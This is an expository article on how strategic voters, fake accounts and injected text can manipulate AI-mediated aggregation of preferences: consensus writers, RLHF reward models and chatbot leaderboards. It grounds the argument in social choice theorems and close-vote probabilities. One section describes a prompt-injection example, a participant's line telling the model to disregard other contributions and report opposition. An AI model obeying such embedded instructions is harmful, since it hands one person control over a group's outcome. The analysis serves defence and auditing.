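# When AI aggregation of human preferences is easiest to manipulate

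## What is aggregated and what counts as manipulation

Preference aggregation combines many people's opinions, rankings or judgments into one collective result. Elections, committees, polls and public consultations all do this. A standing problem in social choice theory, the field that studies such procedures, is strategic voting, in which people misreport what they want to get a better result for themselves.

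Language models now do part of this work. A model can read many written opinions and draft one statement for the whole group, and AI companies train chatbots on the choices of many paid raters. Here, an *aggregator* is any procedure, with or without a language model, that turns many people's inputs into one output. A handful of strategic contributors can manipulate an aggregator on some sets of inputs but not on others. To identify the vulnerable sets, we need to know the inputs, the possible outputs, and what a contributor could gain by interfering.

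### Consensus statements, reward models and leaderboards

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a consensus writer that they call the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. It works on small groups, typically of five, in these steps:

1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The paragraphs run from 10 to 200 words and average 65.
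2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from the paragraphs.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the leading statements.
5. The participants rank the statements they receive, and the same rule picks a winner from these real rankings.
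6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, the participants rank those too, and at the end they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of a voting rule. The method compares statements two at a time and counts how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of pairwise wins, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest win. In 75 test groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to a trained human mediator's 56% of the time.

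A consensus writer does not need such a count. Anyone can paste the same paragraphs into a chatbot and ask for a group statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts an explicit voting rule, which enforces a definite account of representation and leaves something to inspect, with a plain prompt, which only produces a statement. A plain prompt leaves no tally showing how close the result was.

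Reward models aggregate preferences less visibly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, to match the labelers' choices, and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, an early model of this type, learned from the rankings of about forty contractors. The fit usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that a labeler prefers response 1 to response 0 at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)), where r₁ and r₀ are their scores. If three labelers in five prefer response 1, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(3/2), or about 0.41. If one of those three switches, the gap becomes −0.41 and training favors response 0 instead.

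The method assumes a single true reward that every labeler perceives with some noise. Where labelers really disagree, fitting one score to all of them is a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation", according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). It can even amount to a known voting rule, the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* proves that direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, favors responses with higher Borda scores. This equivalence holds only under assumptions about how engineers sample the pairs, and real pipelines often break them.

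Leaderboards aggregate preferences in public. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models, and vote for the better reply. The site fits a score to each model, again with a Bradley–Terry formula, and publishes the ranking.

### A vote among five people

Suppose five residents must advise on lowering the voting age from 18 to 16. Amina, Ben and Carla want the change; Dev and Ewa do not. The majority decides, and a tie leaves the age at 18.

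The *profile* is the full set of inputs, here three votes for and two against. A *misreport* is an input that differs from what its author believes or wants, submitted to get a better outcome. Ewa's vote would be a misreport if she voted for the change in the hope of some advantage. The *margin of victory* is the smallest number of inputs that must change for the outcome to change, regardless of what their authors want. In this vote it is one. A *pivotal input* is one whose removal or replacement changes the outcome while the others stay fixed. Amina's, Ben's and Carla's votes are each pivotal, since removing any one of them makes the count 2–2 and the age stays at 18, but Dev's and Ewa's votes are not.

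| Votes for and against the change | Margin of victory | Pivotal inputs | Fake "against" votes needed to block it | Gain from a misreport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–2 | 1 | The three votes for | 1 | None |
| 4–1 | 2 | None | 3 | None |
| 5–0 | 3 | None | 5 | None |

Manipulability depends on what participants want, whereas the margin and the list of pivotal inputs do not. A profile is *manipulable* if some participant or group can gain by misreporting at it, and an aggregator is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting at any profile.

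The last column of the table holds for every two-option majority vote. Amina can overturn the result, but only in favor of the option she opposes. Ewa wants to overturn it, but her only false vote is a vote for the change, which adds to the majority against her. With any number of voters and any split, a false vote either leaves the winner unchanged or hands the win to the option the voter likes less. Liars who coordinate do no better, because everyone who would welcome a switch to an option already votes for it when honest, so their lies can only take votes away from it. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), a paper mostly about lotteries, the philosopher Allan Gibbard notes in passing that a false ballot in a majority vote between two alternatives "can affect the outcome only to his [the liar's] disadvantage".

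Majority rule between two options is therefore strategyproof whether the vote is 50,001 to 50,000 or a landslide. In a close vote, a single voter can change the result but still can't gain by voting for the option they like less. This assumes that voters care only about which option wins. If the aggregator also publishes the split, or writes that "a narrow majority" was in favor, there are more than two outcomes for voters to care about, and the guarantee no longer holds.

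### Fake participants and injected text

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, counts as manipulation any action that shifts a society's aggregate values toward a result the actor prefers. This includes misreporting one's preferences through tactical voting, changing who counts as a member of society, and feeding adversarial input to the aggregation system. For AI aggregators, the last two need separate treatment from misreports because a narrow split between two options gives no protection against either.

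The simpler kind of manipulation is adding participants. If Dev opens a second account and votes again, the count is 3–3 and the voting age stays at 18. He doesn't misreport his preference, but he inflates the number of people who appear to hold it. Blocking a change that is ahead by *d* votes takes *d* fake votes when ties favor the attacker and *d* + 1 when they do not, so the attack needs the fewest fake votes when the vote is evenly split.

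Prompt injection is text in a contribution that the model treats as an instruction instead of as an opinion. Ewa might end her paragraph with a line telling the model to disregard the other contributions and report that the group opposes the change. A clerk counting hands would ignore that line, but a language model receives opinions and instructions in the same input and may follow it. Ewa would then control the result instead of contributing one opinion to it. Her success doesn't inherently depend on how closely the group is divided, since an injected instruction could in principle overturn even a unanimous group. Whether an even split makes a model easier to steer would have to be tested. In the Habermas Machine, an injected line could affect both the model that drafts statements and the model that predicts rankings. It could not interfere with the participants' own ranking of the statements,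 but the draft they would have wanted may already be missing from the list.

Someone running a two-option vote should therefore focus on verifying that each vote comes from a different real person and on keeping any text away from a model that might act on it. Rewarding honesty doesn't help in such a vote.

### Three or more possible outcomes

With a third option, a voter can again gain by lying. Suppose the residents also consider a voting age of 17, and the option with the most first choices wins, with ties going to the higher age. Amina prefers 16, then 17, then 18. Ben and Carla most want 17, while Dev and Ewa most want 18. If everyone is honest, 17 and 18 tie at two votes each and the age stays at 18, which Amina likes least. If she names 17 as her first choice instead, 17 wins. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives an example of the same tactic with only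 three voters.

Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that replacing first-choice counting with another acceptable rule cannot prevent all such manipulation. Suppose a rule *F* maps each profile of rankings (x₁, …, xₙ) to a single winner without using chance, and accepts every possible ranking from every voter. Suppose also that at least three alternatives can each win at some profile, and that no voter is a dictator, a voter whose favorite among the possible winners is always chosen. Then there is a profile at which some voter *i* can submit a false ranking xᵢ′ and, judging by the true ranking xᵢ, prefer the result F(xᵢ′, x₋ᵢ) to the honest result F(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ), where x₋ᵢ is everyone else's rankings.

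The conclusion can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. With only two possible winners, nobody can gain by lying under majority rule. Under a dictator, the dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else has any influence. Limiting the rankings that people can hold can also prevent manipulation. For example, if residents are choosing a voting age and each likes an age less the further it is from their favorite in either direction, the group can take the median of the favorites. For 16, 17, 17, 18 and 18 the median is 17, and nobody can pull it their way by lying. The average is 17.2, and Ewa, who favors 18, can raise it to exactly 18 by claiming to want 22. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes the same maneuver in expert committees that average their estimates. It also identifies a drawback of the median, which is that taking it separately on several logically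 connected questions can leave the group with an inconsistent set of judgments. This matters for consensus statements because they usually answer several connected questions at once.

The theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile but doesn't establish how many there are. They may be rare. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) note in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that under a first-choice count of *n* random ballots, a single voter can manipulate at most a share of profiles on the order of 1/√n. In a small election, a computer can check every case. Five voters ranking three options produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles, each with 25 possible single-voter lies. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) uses this kind of exhaustive search to identify which false ballots would benefit a voter, then tests whether a language model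 finds them.

Some theorists hold that supporters of democracy should not worry about tactical voting, since voters who desert a hopeless candidate may only be doing what a runoff would do for them. Conitzer and Walsh reply that voters can abandon a widely liked option because each expects the others to, and that afterwards nobody can tell how popular it was. The second problem is serious for anyone collecting opinions to decide how an AI system should behave, because their aim is to record what people want.

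### Models that sample their output

The theorem as stated covers deterministic rules, but language models usually draw each next word from a probability distribution. The same five paragraphs can therefore yield different statements on different runs, so the profile determines a lottery over statements.

Gibbard's 1977 paper studies this kind of object, which he calls a *decision scheme*. A decision scheme takes the voters' rankings and assigns each alternative a probability of winning. A voter manipulates it by submitting a false ranking that yields a lottery with higher expected utility. Suppose honest paragraphs give the ages 16, 17 and 18 chances of 10%, 40% and 50%, and Amina can shift these to 5%, 60% and 35% by pretending that 17 is her favorite. If she values the three outcomes at 10, 6 and 0, her expected utility is 3.4 from honesty and 4.1 from lying. Lying benefits her in expectation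 even though no one can predict which statement will come out.

Gibbard proved that a decision scheme is strategyproof only if it is a probability mixture of *unilateral* schemes, in which only one voter can affect the outcome, and *duple* schemes, in which only two fixed alternatives can ever win. For example, drawing one ballot at random and following it is strategyproof, and so is drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them. If we also make the modest demand that an alternative never wins when everyone ranks some other one above it, then with three or more alternatives, only a random choice of dictator remains. Gibbard called his examples unattractive, and Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, similarly concludes that such schemes are unfair to voters or alternatives, or rely heavily on chance.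 A consensus writer built to this standard would defeat its own purpose, because it would pick one participant at random and print that person's view.

These results concern ranked ballots, while participants in an AI consultation write prose. Two companion papers largely close this gap. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) allows voters to submit anything, provided chance plays no part, and shows that only a trivial procedure gives every participant a best move that does not depend on what the others do. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis of lotteries to any finite set of moves. The set of paragraphs of at most 200 words is immense but finite, as is any set of statements of limited length, so the analysis also applies when participants write prose and a model samples the result at random.

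### Why free text reopens the question

A yes-or-no question can have more than two outcomes when the answer is a written paragraph. The residents' statement could endorse voting at 16 for local elections only, recommend a trial, or support the change while focusing on the objections. The show of hands only let Ewa vote for or against the change, but in writing she can exaggerate. She may be willing to accept a trial and still write as though any change would be intolerable, because a mediator looking for middle ground might then settle nearer to her position.

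How much participants can gain by exaggerating depends on the rule that combines their preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a legislative simulation in which a mediator adopts the candidate statement with the highest mean rating. A participant can hurt a tolerable statement's chances more by giving it the lowest rating than by giving it an honest, moderate one. Rankings limit this because a participant can place a statement last but cannot show how far below the others they consider it. Tessler and colleagues give the same reason for preferring rankings to rules that add up strengths of preference.

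They also acknowledge that the Habermas Machine assumes sincere input and that nobody has worked out how a rational participant would manipulate it. Participants write in private and cannot see one another's preferences, which makes it harder to find a lie that would help them, though people who use the machine repeatedly may learn what influences it. The 2024 experiments suggest one possible strategy. The first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and after the critiques that weight rose to 0.36. If objecting earns extra weight, a participant who is fairly content with a draft may benefit from objecting anyway. The experiments cannot show whether people would do so with a real policy at stake.

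Reward models and leaderboards can be manipulated even though each comparison offers only two options, because the votes help decide among many outcomes. On a leaderboard, each vote between two replies feeds a ranking of many models. A visitor who wants a particular model on top, and can recognize its closest rival by its style, gains by voting against that rival whenever it faces a weak opponent, even when the rival's reply is plainly better. Labelers can likewise vote against a type of response they want the chatbot to avoid, and those paid according to how well they agree with others have a further motive to misreport. No single comparison would look suspicious, since reasonable people differ over which reply is better.

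## How the spread of opinion sets a small group's power

The number of strategic contributors needed to change a result depends mostly on how the honest inputs are distributed. A few extra votes or false rankings can decide the result when two options are nearly level, but not when one is far ahead. Social choice theorists have worked out how often honest votes and ranked ballots produce a near tie, and how large a group must be to exploit one.

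### Why evenly divided populations produce close counts

Suppose *n* honest people vote yes or no independently, each equally likely to choose either. If each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1, the sum is the lead of yes over no. Each vote has mean 0 and variance 1, and variances of independent quantities add, so the lead has variance *n* and standard deviation √n, which is about 32 votes for 1,000 people. The lead roughly follows a bell curve, so it falls within 32 votes of zero about two-thirds of the time and within 63 votes about 95% of the time.

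Suppose *B* hostile voters then join and vote as one. They can cancel a lead of up to *B* votes. If *B* is much smaller than √n, the honest lead is usually larger than *B*, and the chance that they can cancel it is roughly 0.8 × B/√n. If *B* is several times √n, they can almost always cancel it. To keep the same chance as the honest population grows, a hostile group therefore has to grow only with the square root of that population. Among 100 times as many honest voters, it needs ten times as many members.

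Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a version of this square-root rule for scoring rules, such as first-choice counting and the Borda count, in which each place in a voter's ranking earns a set number of points. If the top place earns α points, *B* colluding voters can shrink the gap between two options by at most αB, so they cannot unseat a leader who is ahead of every rival by more than that. The gap between any two options is a sum of *n* independent differences, one per voter. By the central limit theorem, the chance that such a sum lands in a window of width αB is at most of order B/√n, wherever its average lies. With a fixed number of options, adding up the chances over all pairs only multiplies this by a constant. The voters must be independent, with some randomness in how each of them compares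 any two options, but they can have different leanings.

For groups larger than √n that are still a vanishing share of the electorate, Procaccia and Rosenschein also assume that every honest voter draws from the same distribution of opinion. If two or more options tie for the highest expected score, the group can almost always choose which of them wins, but it can't elect anything else. If a single option has the highest expected score, it wins whatever the group does. They also assume that the colluders know how everyone else voted. With three or more options, a group that has to guess the other votes will do worse.

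Most rules in common use behave the same way. Xia and Conitzer, in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the result to rules in which each ballot contributes a list of scores and the outcome depends only on the order of the totals. They knew of no commonly studied rule outside this class. For a group whose size grows as nᵖ, with *p* below 1/2, the chance that the group can manipulate a random profile falls at least as fast as n^(p−1/2). For example, if the group grows as the fourth root of *n*, the chance falls at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4).

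### A thousand honest votes and ten hostile ones

With two options, we can calculate the chance of a close vote directly. If each of 1,000 honest voters independently says yes with probability *p*, and *X* is the number who do, then yes leads no by 2X − 1,000 votes. The vote is within ten of a tie when *X* is between 495 and 505. The chance of this is the sum of C(1000, x) pˣ (1 − p)^(1000−x) over those eleven values.

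A bell curve gives nearly the same answer with less work. When *p* is 0.5, *X* has mean 500 and standard deviation √250, or 15.8. The window from 494.5 to 505.5 extends 0.35 standard deviations on either side of the mean and contains 27% of the curve. When *p* is 0.55, the mean moves to 550 and the window, now 2.8 to 3.5 standard deviations below it, contains 0.2% of the curve. When *p* is 0.60, the near edge of the window is 6.1 standard deviations from the mean. The bell curve is less accurate that far out, but the exact sum gives a probability of about three in four billion.

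| True split among honest voters | Exact tie | Lead of at most 10 | Lead of at most 30 | Lead of at most 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 2.5% | 27% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 55/45 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 51% |
| 60/40 | 1 in 29 billion | Under 1 in a billion | 3 in 100 million | 0.07% |

The column for exact ties gives the chance that one extra voter decides the result. With 1,000 other votes, the lead is always an even number, so one vote can change the outcome only by breaking a tie. When opinion is evenly split, this chance is about √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of other votes.

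Ten voters with a fixed aim have somewhat less power than the 27% suggests. If they all want no to win, they have nothing to change when no already leads narrowly. Yes leads by between 2 and 10 votes about 12% of the time, and in those cases the ten can overturn the result or force a tie by adding their votes, without misreporting what they want.

How evenly opinion is split matters far more than the size of the group. In an evenly divided population, going from ten hostile votes to thirty raises the group's chance of success from 27% to 67%. Moving the population from 50/50 to 55/45 cuts the chance for ten votes more than a hundredfold, though a pollster with a small sample could easily miss a shift of that size. The group would need about 100 members to have an even chance against a 55/45 split.

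### From almost no power to almost complete power

Theorems about groups much smaller or much larger than √n don't cover groups close to √n. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, proved that power grows smoothly in this range, with no critical size at which a harmless group suddenly gains control. They study groups of size *c*√n. They assume a fixed number of options, each with a real chance of winning; a rule that treats voters alike; and independent ballots from one distribution that gives every ranking some minimum probability. For generalized scoring rules, the chance that a group can change the outcome is then at most a constant times *c*, lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive *c*, and rises without jumps or kinks.

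In an evenly split two-option vote, a group of 0.1√n extra voters can overturn the honest lead about 8% of the time, a group of 0.5√n about 38%, a group of √n about 68%, and a group of 2√n about 95%. With 1,000 honest voters, these groups have about 3, 16, 32 and 63 members. There is no group size below which the result is safe, because each extra member adds some risk until the risk levels off.

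The results of Mossel and colleagues apply both to a group chosen in advance, such as a ring of colluding accounts, and to whichever group is best placed to change the outcome, which is the group the margin of victory concerns.

The argument for why large groups are so powerful assumes that voters' rankings are independent. If an option wins in at least a fixed share of random profiles, then in nearly every profile, changing at most a few multiples of √n ballots can make it win. Since the rule treats voters alike, a group can make those changes if it contains enough people with each ranking, and a large random group almost always does.

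Mossel and colleagues also give a formula for a group size large enough to succeed with any chosen probability. For three equally popular options and a 90% chance, it gives *c* ≈ 386. A group of 386√*n* is larger than the whole electorate until there are about 149,000 voters. The size actually needed is probably much smaller, because 1.6√*n* extra votes are enough in 90% of cases in an even two-option vote. The theorem gives the shape of the curve and how it scales with *n*, but an operator who needs a specific group size has to calculate or simulate it.

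### Xia's bound and its four cases

Ballots drawn uniformly at random, which these theorems often assume, are a poor model of real opinion. Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, replaces them with a *semi-random* model that generates a profile in three steps:

1. An imaginary adversary picks a distribution of opinion for each voter from an allowed set, choosing whatever makes trouble most likely.
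2. Each voter's ballot is drawn independently from that voter's distribution.
3. A second adversary sees the ballots and may alter up to a fraction ψ of them.

A group of up to *B* voters then tries to change the result. Xia treats this group as separate from the two adversaries, which represent bad luck and bad data.

With no altered ballots (ψ = 0), the chance that a group of *B* members can manipulate the result is of order min(B/√n, 1), so each additional member, up to about √n, adds roughly the same amount to that chance. This holds for three or more options under first-choice counting, Borda, the single transferable vote and several other rules, including the Schulze method, provided the allowed distributions can average out to an even spread over all rankings. The same formula gives the chance that the margin of victory is at most *B*. It is also an upper limit for every generalized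 scoring rule, even when the distributions can't average out this way.

Away from ties the chance can be much smaller. Xia's general theorem has four cases:

1. The chance is zero if no profile lets a group of that size succeed. For example, under the veto rule each voter rejects one option and the option with the fewest rejections wins. No group that prefers the last-placed option to the winner can lift it into first place.
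2. The chance is exponentially small in *n* if honest opinion is centered where even an unlimited number of willing voters could not bring about the change.
3. If honest opinion can be centered on a tie, the chance rises with *B* and levels off once *B* is around √n.
4. If honest opinion is centered away from any tie, but a fixed share of voters could cover the distance, the chance stays exponentially small until *B* reaches about that share of *n*. It then rises sharply.

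Uneven two-option votes follow the pattern in case 4. The chance of an exact tie among *n* honest voters is close to √(2/πn) × (4p(1−p))^(n/2). At 50/50 the second factor is 1, so the chance falls only in proportion to 1/√n. At 60/40 the second factor is 0.96^(n/2), so every additional 100 honest voters cut the chance by a factor of nearly eight. Adding participants therefore protects a lopsided result much better than an even one, and it doesn't make an evenly divided question safe from a group that can recruit at the same rate.

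The theorem does not cover group sizes at the threshold in case 4, and the constants hidden in its bounds may grow exponentially with the number of options. Dividing *B* by √n is a sound way to compare two consultations of the same kind, but it does not give a reliable percentage for either.

### When a fixed share of the inputs is corrupt

Ten hostile votes lose power as the honest population grows. When opinion is split 50/50, they can erase the leading option's margin among honest voters 27% of the time with 1,000 honest voters, 2.8% with 100,000 and 0.28% with ten million. A hostile group equal to 1% of the honest population gains power as that population grows. With 100,000 honest voters, it has 1,000 votes against a typical margin of about 316, and can erase the margin 99.8% of the time.

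Xia's result for ψ above zero generalizes this. The number of corrupted ballots is ψn, which eventually exceeds any multiple of √n. Except for goals that no profile allows, the chance of influence then depends on whether the corrupted share is large enough to move typical honest opinion to a tie. If it is, the chance does not shrink to zero, however many people take part. Otherwise, the chance is still exponentially small.

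In a two-option vote, switching a ballot from one option to the other changes the lead by two, while adding a ballot changes it by one. If *n* voters are split 55/45, the expected lead is 0.1*n*, so an attacker has to switch about 5% of the ballots or add hostile ones equal to about 10% of the honest total. As the number of voters grows, an attack that switches 4% of ballots becomes less likely to succeed, while one that switches 6% becomes more likely to. If opinion is split exactly 50/50, switching any fixed share of ballots, however small, is enough in a sufficiently large vote.

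In preference aggregation, it matters whether dishonest inputs come as a fixed number or a fixed share. A few activists who dislike a policy are closer to a fixed number. If 3% of a paid labeling workforce clicks without reading or follows a private agenda, hiring ten times as many labelers from the same pool leaves the share at 3%. The larger dataset reduces the random noise around the average but not the bias.

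### How common manipulable profiles are under any rule

All these results concern particular families of rules. The quantitative Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems apply more broadly, and they limit how rare a designer can make manipulable profiles by inventing some other rule. They assume that every voter picks a ranking uniformly at random. They measure how far a rule is from being non-manipulable by ε, the share of profiles whose outcome a designer would have to change to make the rule non-manipulable.

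Friedgut and colleagues proved the result for three options. Suppose one voter in a random profile swaps their ballot for a random one. The chance that the swap benefits that voter, added up over all voters, is at least Cε⁶, or C′ε² if the rule treats the options alike. C and C′ are fixed constants, and ε measures the rule's distance from a dictatorship and from rules with only two possible winners. Friedgut and colleagues describe the value of C from their proof as extremely low.

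In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018) studied rules that choose among four or more options and treat them all alike. They showed that the manipulable share of profiles is at least ε²/(10⁴ n³ q³⁰), where *q* is the number of options and ε measures the rule's distance from a dictatorship. Their proof treats each profile as a point on a network, joins profiles that differ in one person's ballot, and divides the network into regions by winner. Manipulable profiles occur where three regions meet, and the proof sets a lower bound on how common these meeting places are.

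Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement to treat all options alike. Their example is a search engine whose child-safe mode prevents some pages from ever ranking first. A consensus writer that refuses to produce certain statements also treats options unequally. Their lower bound for *k* options is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

These numbers are far too small to be useful. For five people and three options, the bound of Mossel and Rácz is about 10⁻¹⁶⁵ even with ε set to 1. The original theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of 7,776, which is a far larger share. With 1,000 voters the bound is around 10⁻³¹⁹, while Xia's result for common rules is of order 1/√n, or about 3%. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimize them.

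For uniformly random ballots, the theorems show that as the number of voters *n* grows, the share of manipulable profiles can't shrink faster than some fixed power of *n* under a rule that stays far from every non-manipulable one, so no such rule can make manipulation exponentially rare. Friedgut and colleagues note that no theorem of this kind can hold for every distribution, since opinion might be concentrated entirely on profiles that nobody can manipulate. A designer can therefore gain more from knowing how opinion is spread than from searching for a better rule.

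### Voters who move together

Real voters' opinions are correlated because voters share news sources, and members of an organization may all submit the same view. The effect on a small group's power depends on how far these connections extend.

Suppose the 1,000 honest voters belong to 50 blocs of 20, and each bloc votes as one with a 50% chance of either side. The standard deviation of the lead rises from 32 votes to 20 × √50, or 141. Ten hostile voters can affect the result only when the blocs split exactly 25–25, so their chance of doing so falls from 27% to 11%. Someone who can deliver an extra bloc of 20 also has an 11% chance of deciding the result, compared with 2.5% for one extra voter when everyone votes independently. Blocs therefore reduce the power of outsiders but increase the power of anyone who can direct a bloc. If the blocs stay the same size as the population grows, the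 standard deviation of the lead still grows in proportion to √n.

When some influences reach the whole population, a small group's chance of changing the result falls faster as the population grows. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances to Influence an Election* uses the Impartial Anonymous Culture model, which treats every possible tally of rankings as equally likely. For scoring rules and rules that eliminate options in stages, the chance that *k* of *n* voters can influence the result is then at most of order k/n instead of k/√n. Slinko attributes this to a more homogeneous society having fewer close elections, so a coalition needs a substantial fraction of the population to have much chance.

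With two options and 1,000 voters, the model makes every yes count from 0 to 1,000 equally likely. The chance of a lead of at most ten votes is then 11/1,001, or 1.1%, compared with 27% when each voter independently has a 50% chance of choosing either option. For three options, Slinko cites other researchers' exact results for a single manipulator in a large electorate of n voters. The chance of manipulation is about 25/(12n) under Borda and 5/(4n) under the Copeland rule, which ranks options by their pairwise wins. For 1,000 voters, that is roughly 0.2% and 0.1%.

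*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested the 1/√n prediction on US and European elections and rejected it, finding that the chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) estimated this chance for the 2008 US presidential election by multiplying the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state would be tied. In the most favorable states, the result was about 1 in 10 million.

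The chance that one vote among *n* is decisive can't be much lower than 1/n unless the result is almost certain. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), derives this by assuming only that the forecast of the vote share has one peak. One way to reconstruct the argument is to suppose that the underdog has a chance *q* of winning and the peak is on the favorite's side. Across the half of the range where the underdog wins, the forecast curve is then highest at the 50% mark. Its height there is at least its average height over that half, which is 2q. An exact tie takes up about 1/n of the range, so its chance is at least about 2q/n. With 1,000 voters and an underdog given a 10% chance, that is 1 in 5,000.

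The 1/√n and 1/n results apply in different situations. Before a consultation, its organizer rarely knows the true split, so the chance that a random topic is close enough to exploit may be nearer to k/n. Once early responses or polls show that a particular topic divides people evenly, the square-root calculation is the better guide for that topic. Attackers can also judge which topics are evenly divided. If they can choose which of 500 questions to target, they will pick those, so the safety of the average question is little reassurance.

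### Several options close together

With more options, there are more pairs that could be nearly tied. If 1,000 independent voters each pick one of three equally popular options, the top two finish within ten votes of each other about 43% of the time, compared with 27% when there are only two options. All three finish within ten votes of one another about 9% of the time, and in those cases ten extra voters can lift any of the three to at least a tie for first place.

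Electing the last-placed option is harder than changing the winner, because that option must be close to every rival at once. Xia shows that, for *m* options under scoring rules other than veto, the chance that a group can gain by making the last-placed option win is of order min(B/√n, 1) raised to the power m − 1. Doubling a small group therefore roughly quadruples its chance with three options and raises it about sixteenfold with five, though from a much lower starting point. A group that would accept any of several alternatives to the current winner is much more likely to succeed than one that insists on a particular unpopular option.

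Findings for three options may not hold for longer lists. Pritchard and Wilson (2009) compared how many voters a manipulator would have to recruit under different scoring rules, and found that resistance to manipulation is quite different with five or six candidates than with three or four, the more commonly studied cases. Consensus writers often choose among many drafts, some of them close paraphrases. Participants tend to rate similar drafts similarly, so a small group can decide which of them is chosen. This is mostly harmless because the drafts agree on most points, but it matters if one contains a qualification that the other lacks.

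### Unfamiliar rules and groups of five

The square-root rule requires that each input move the totals by a limited amount and that we know where ties occur. Ties can occur away from an even split. If a proposal needs two-thirds support, the vulnerable population is one split 67/33, while a 50/50 population is more than ten standard deviations from the threshold when 1,000 people vote. An abstention band similarly moves the vulnerable points to its edges. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, gives an artificial voting rule that is an exception to the square-root rule. One option wins only if its lead is at least n^γ, for some fixed γ between 1/2 and 1, so an evenly divided population leaves it short by more than any multiple of √n but less than any fixed share of *n*.

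A language model that reads paragraphs and writes a statement may satisfy neither requirement. It may give more weight to a long or vivid contribution, or to the one it reads last, and there is no tally to show when one statement would replace another. If one paragraph can count for as much as twenty, ten hostile contributors have the power of two hundred. Prompt injection is the extreme case of this. The theorems apply to a voting stage, such as the Schulze count in the Habermas Machine, but the drafting stage has to be studied by experiment.

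The theorems also describe what happens as *n* goes to infinity, and Xia notes in the 2012 paper that the rate of convergence is unknown. Many AI-mediated deliberations involve about five people. In a two-option vote, the fifth member is decisive if the other four split 2–2. This happens 37.5% of the time when each of them is equally likely to take either side, 34.6% at 60/40 and 15.4% at 80/20. Moving from 50/50 to 60/40 makes little difference in a group of five, whereas among 1,000 voters it reduced a single voter's chance of being decisive from 2.5% to 1 in 29 billion.

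One participant in a group of five supplies 20% of the input, so a single dishonest member corrupts a large share of it. Drawing the group from a population with lopsided opinions gives little protection, because the other four members can easily split two against two. For groups this small, the operator has to examine the submitted inputs and, where the aggregation rule is explicit, check every possible change to them.

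## Measuring the margin and auditing the count

Once people have submitted their inputs, an operator can calculate how close the result was instead of predicting it. The calculation depends on which kind of change to the inputs is considered. The margin of victory covers only inputs that change from one answer to another. Xia treats adding votes and deleting votes as separate ways to influence an election, and each needs its own measure. The *deletion margin* is the smallest number of inputs whose removal changes the outcome, and the *addition margin* is the smallest number of new inputs that changes it.

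Suppose a city receives 2,000 comments on a proposal, 1,400 for and 600 against, and will adopt it only if at least two-thirds of the comments support it.

| What happens to the comments | Fewest needed to block the proposal | A possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "For" comments turn into "against" | 67 | An AI misreads them |
| New "against" comments arrive | 101 | Someone opens fake accounts |
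| "For" comments disappear | 201 | A spam filter removes genuine comments |

The proposal needs 1,333.3 supporting comments and has 66.7 to spare. If *t* is the required share, changing a comment from "for" to "against" uses up 1 of that surplus, adding an "against" uses up *t*, and deleting a "for" uses up 1 − *t*. Under simple majority rule, *t* is one half, so the deletion and addition margins are equal, and both are about twice the margin of victory. If a tie blocks the proposal, a 1,040–960 split has a margin of victory of 40 and deletion and addition margins of 80.

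The operator should compare each margin with the number of inputs that the corresponding failure could affect. A deletion margin of 80 is comfortable if the spam filter removed only a dozen comments, but an addition margin of 80 is too small if one person can open 80 accounts in an afternoon.

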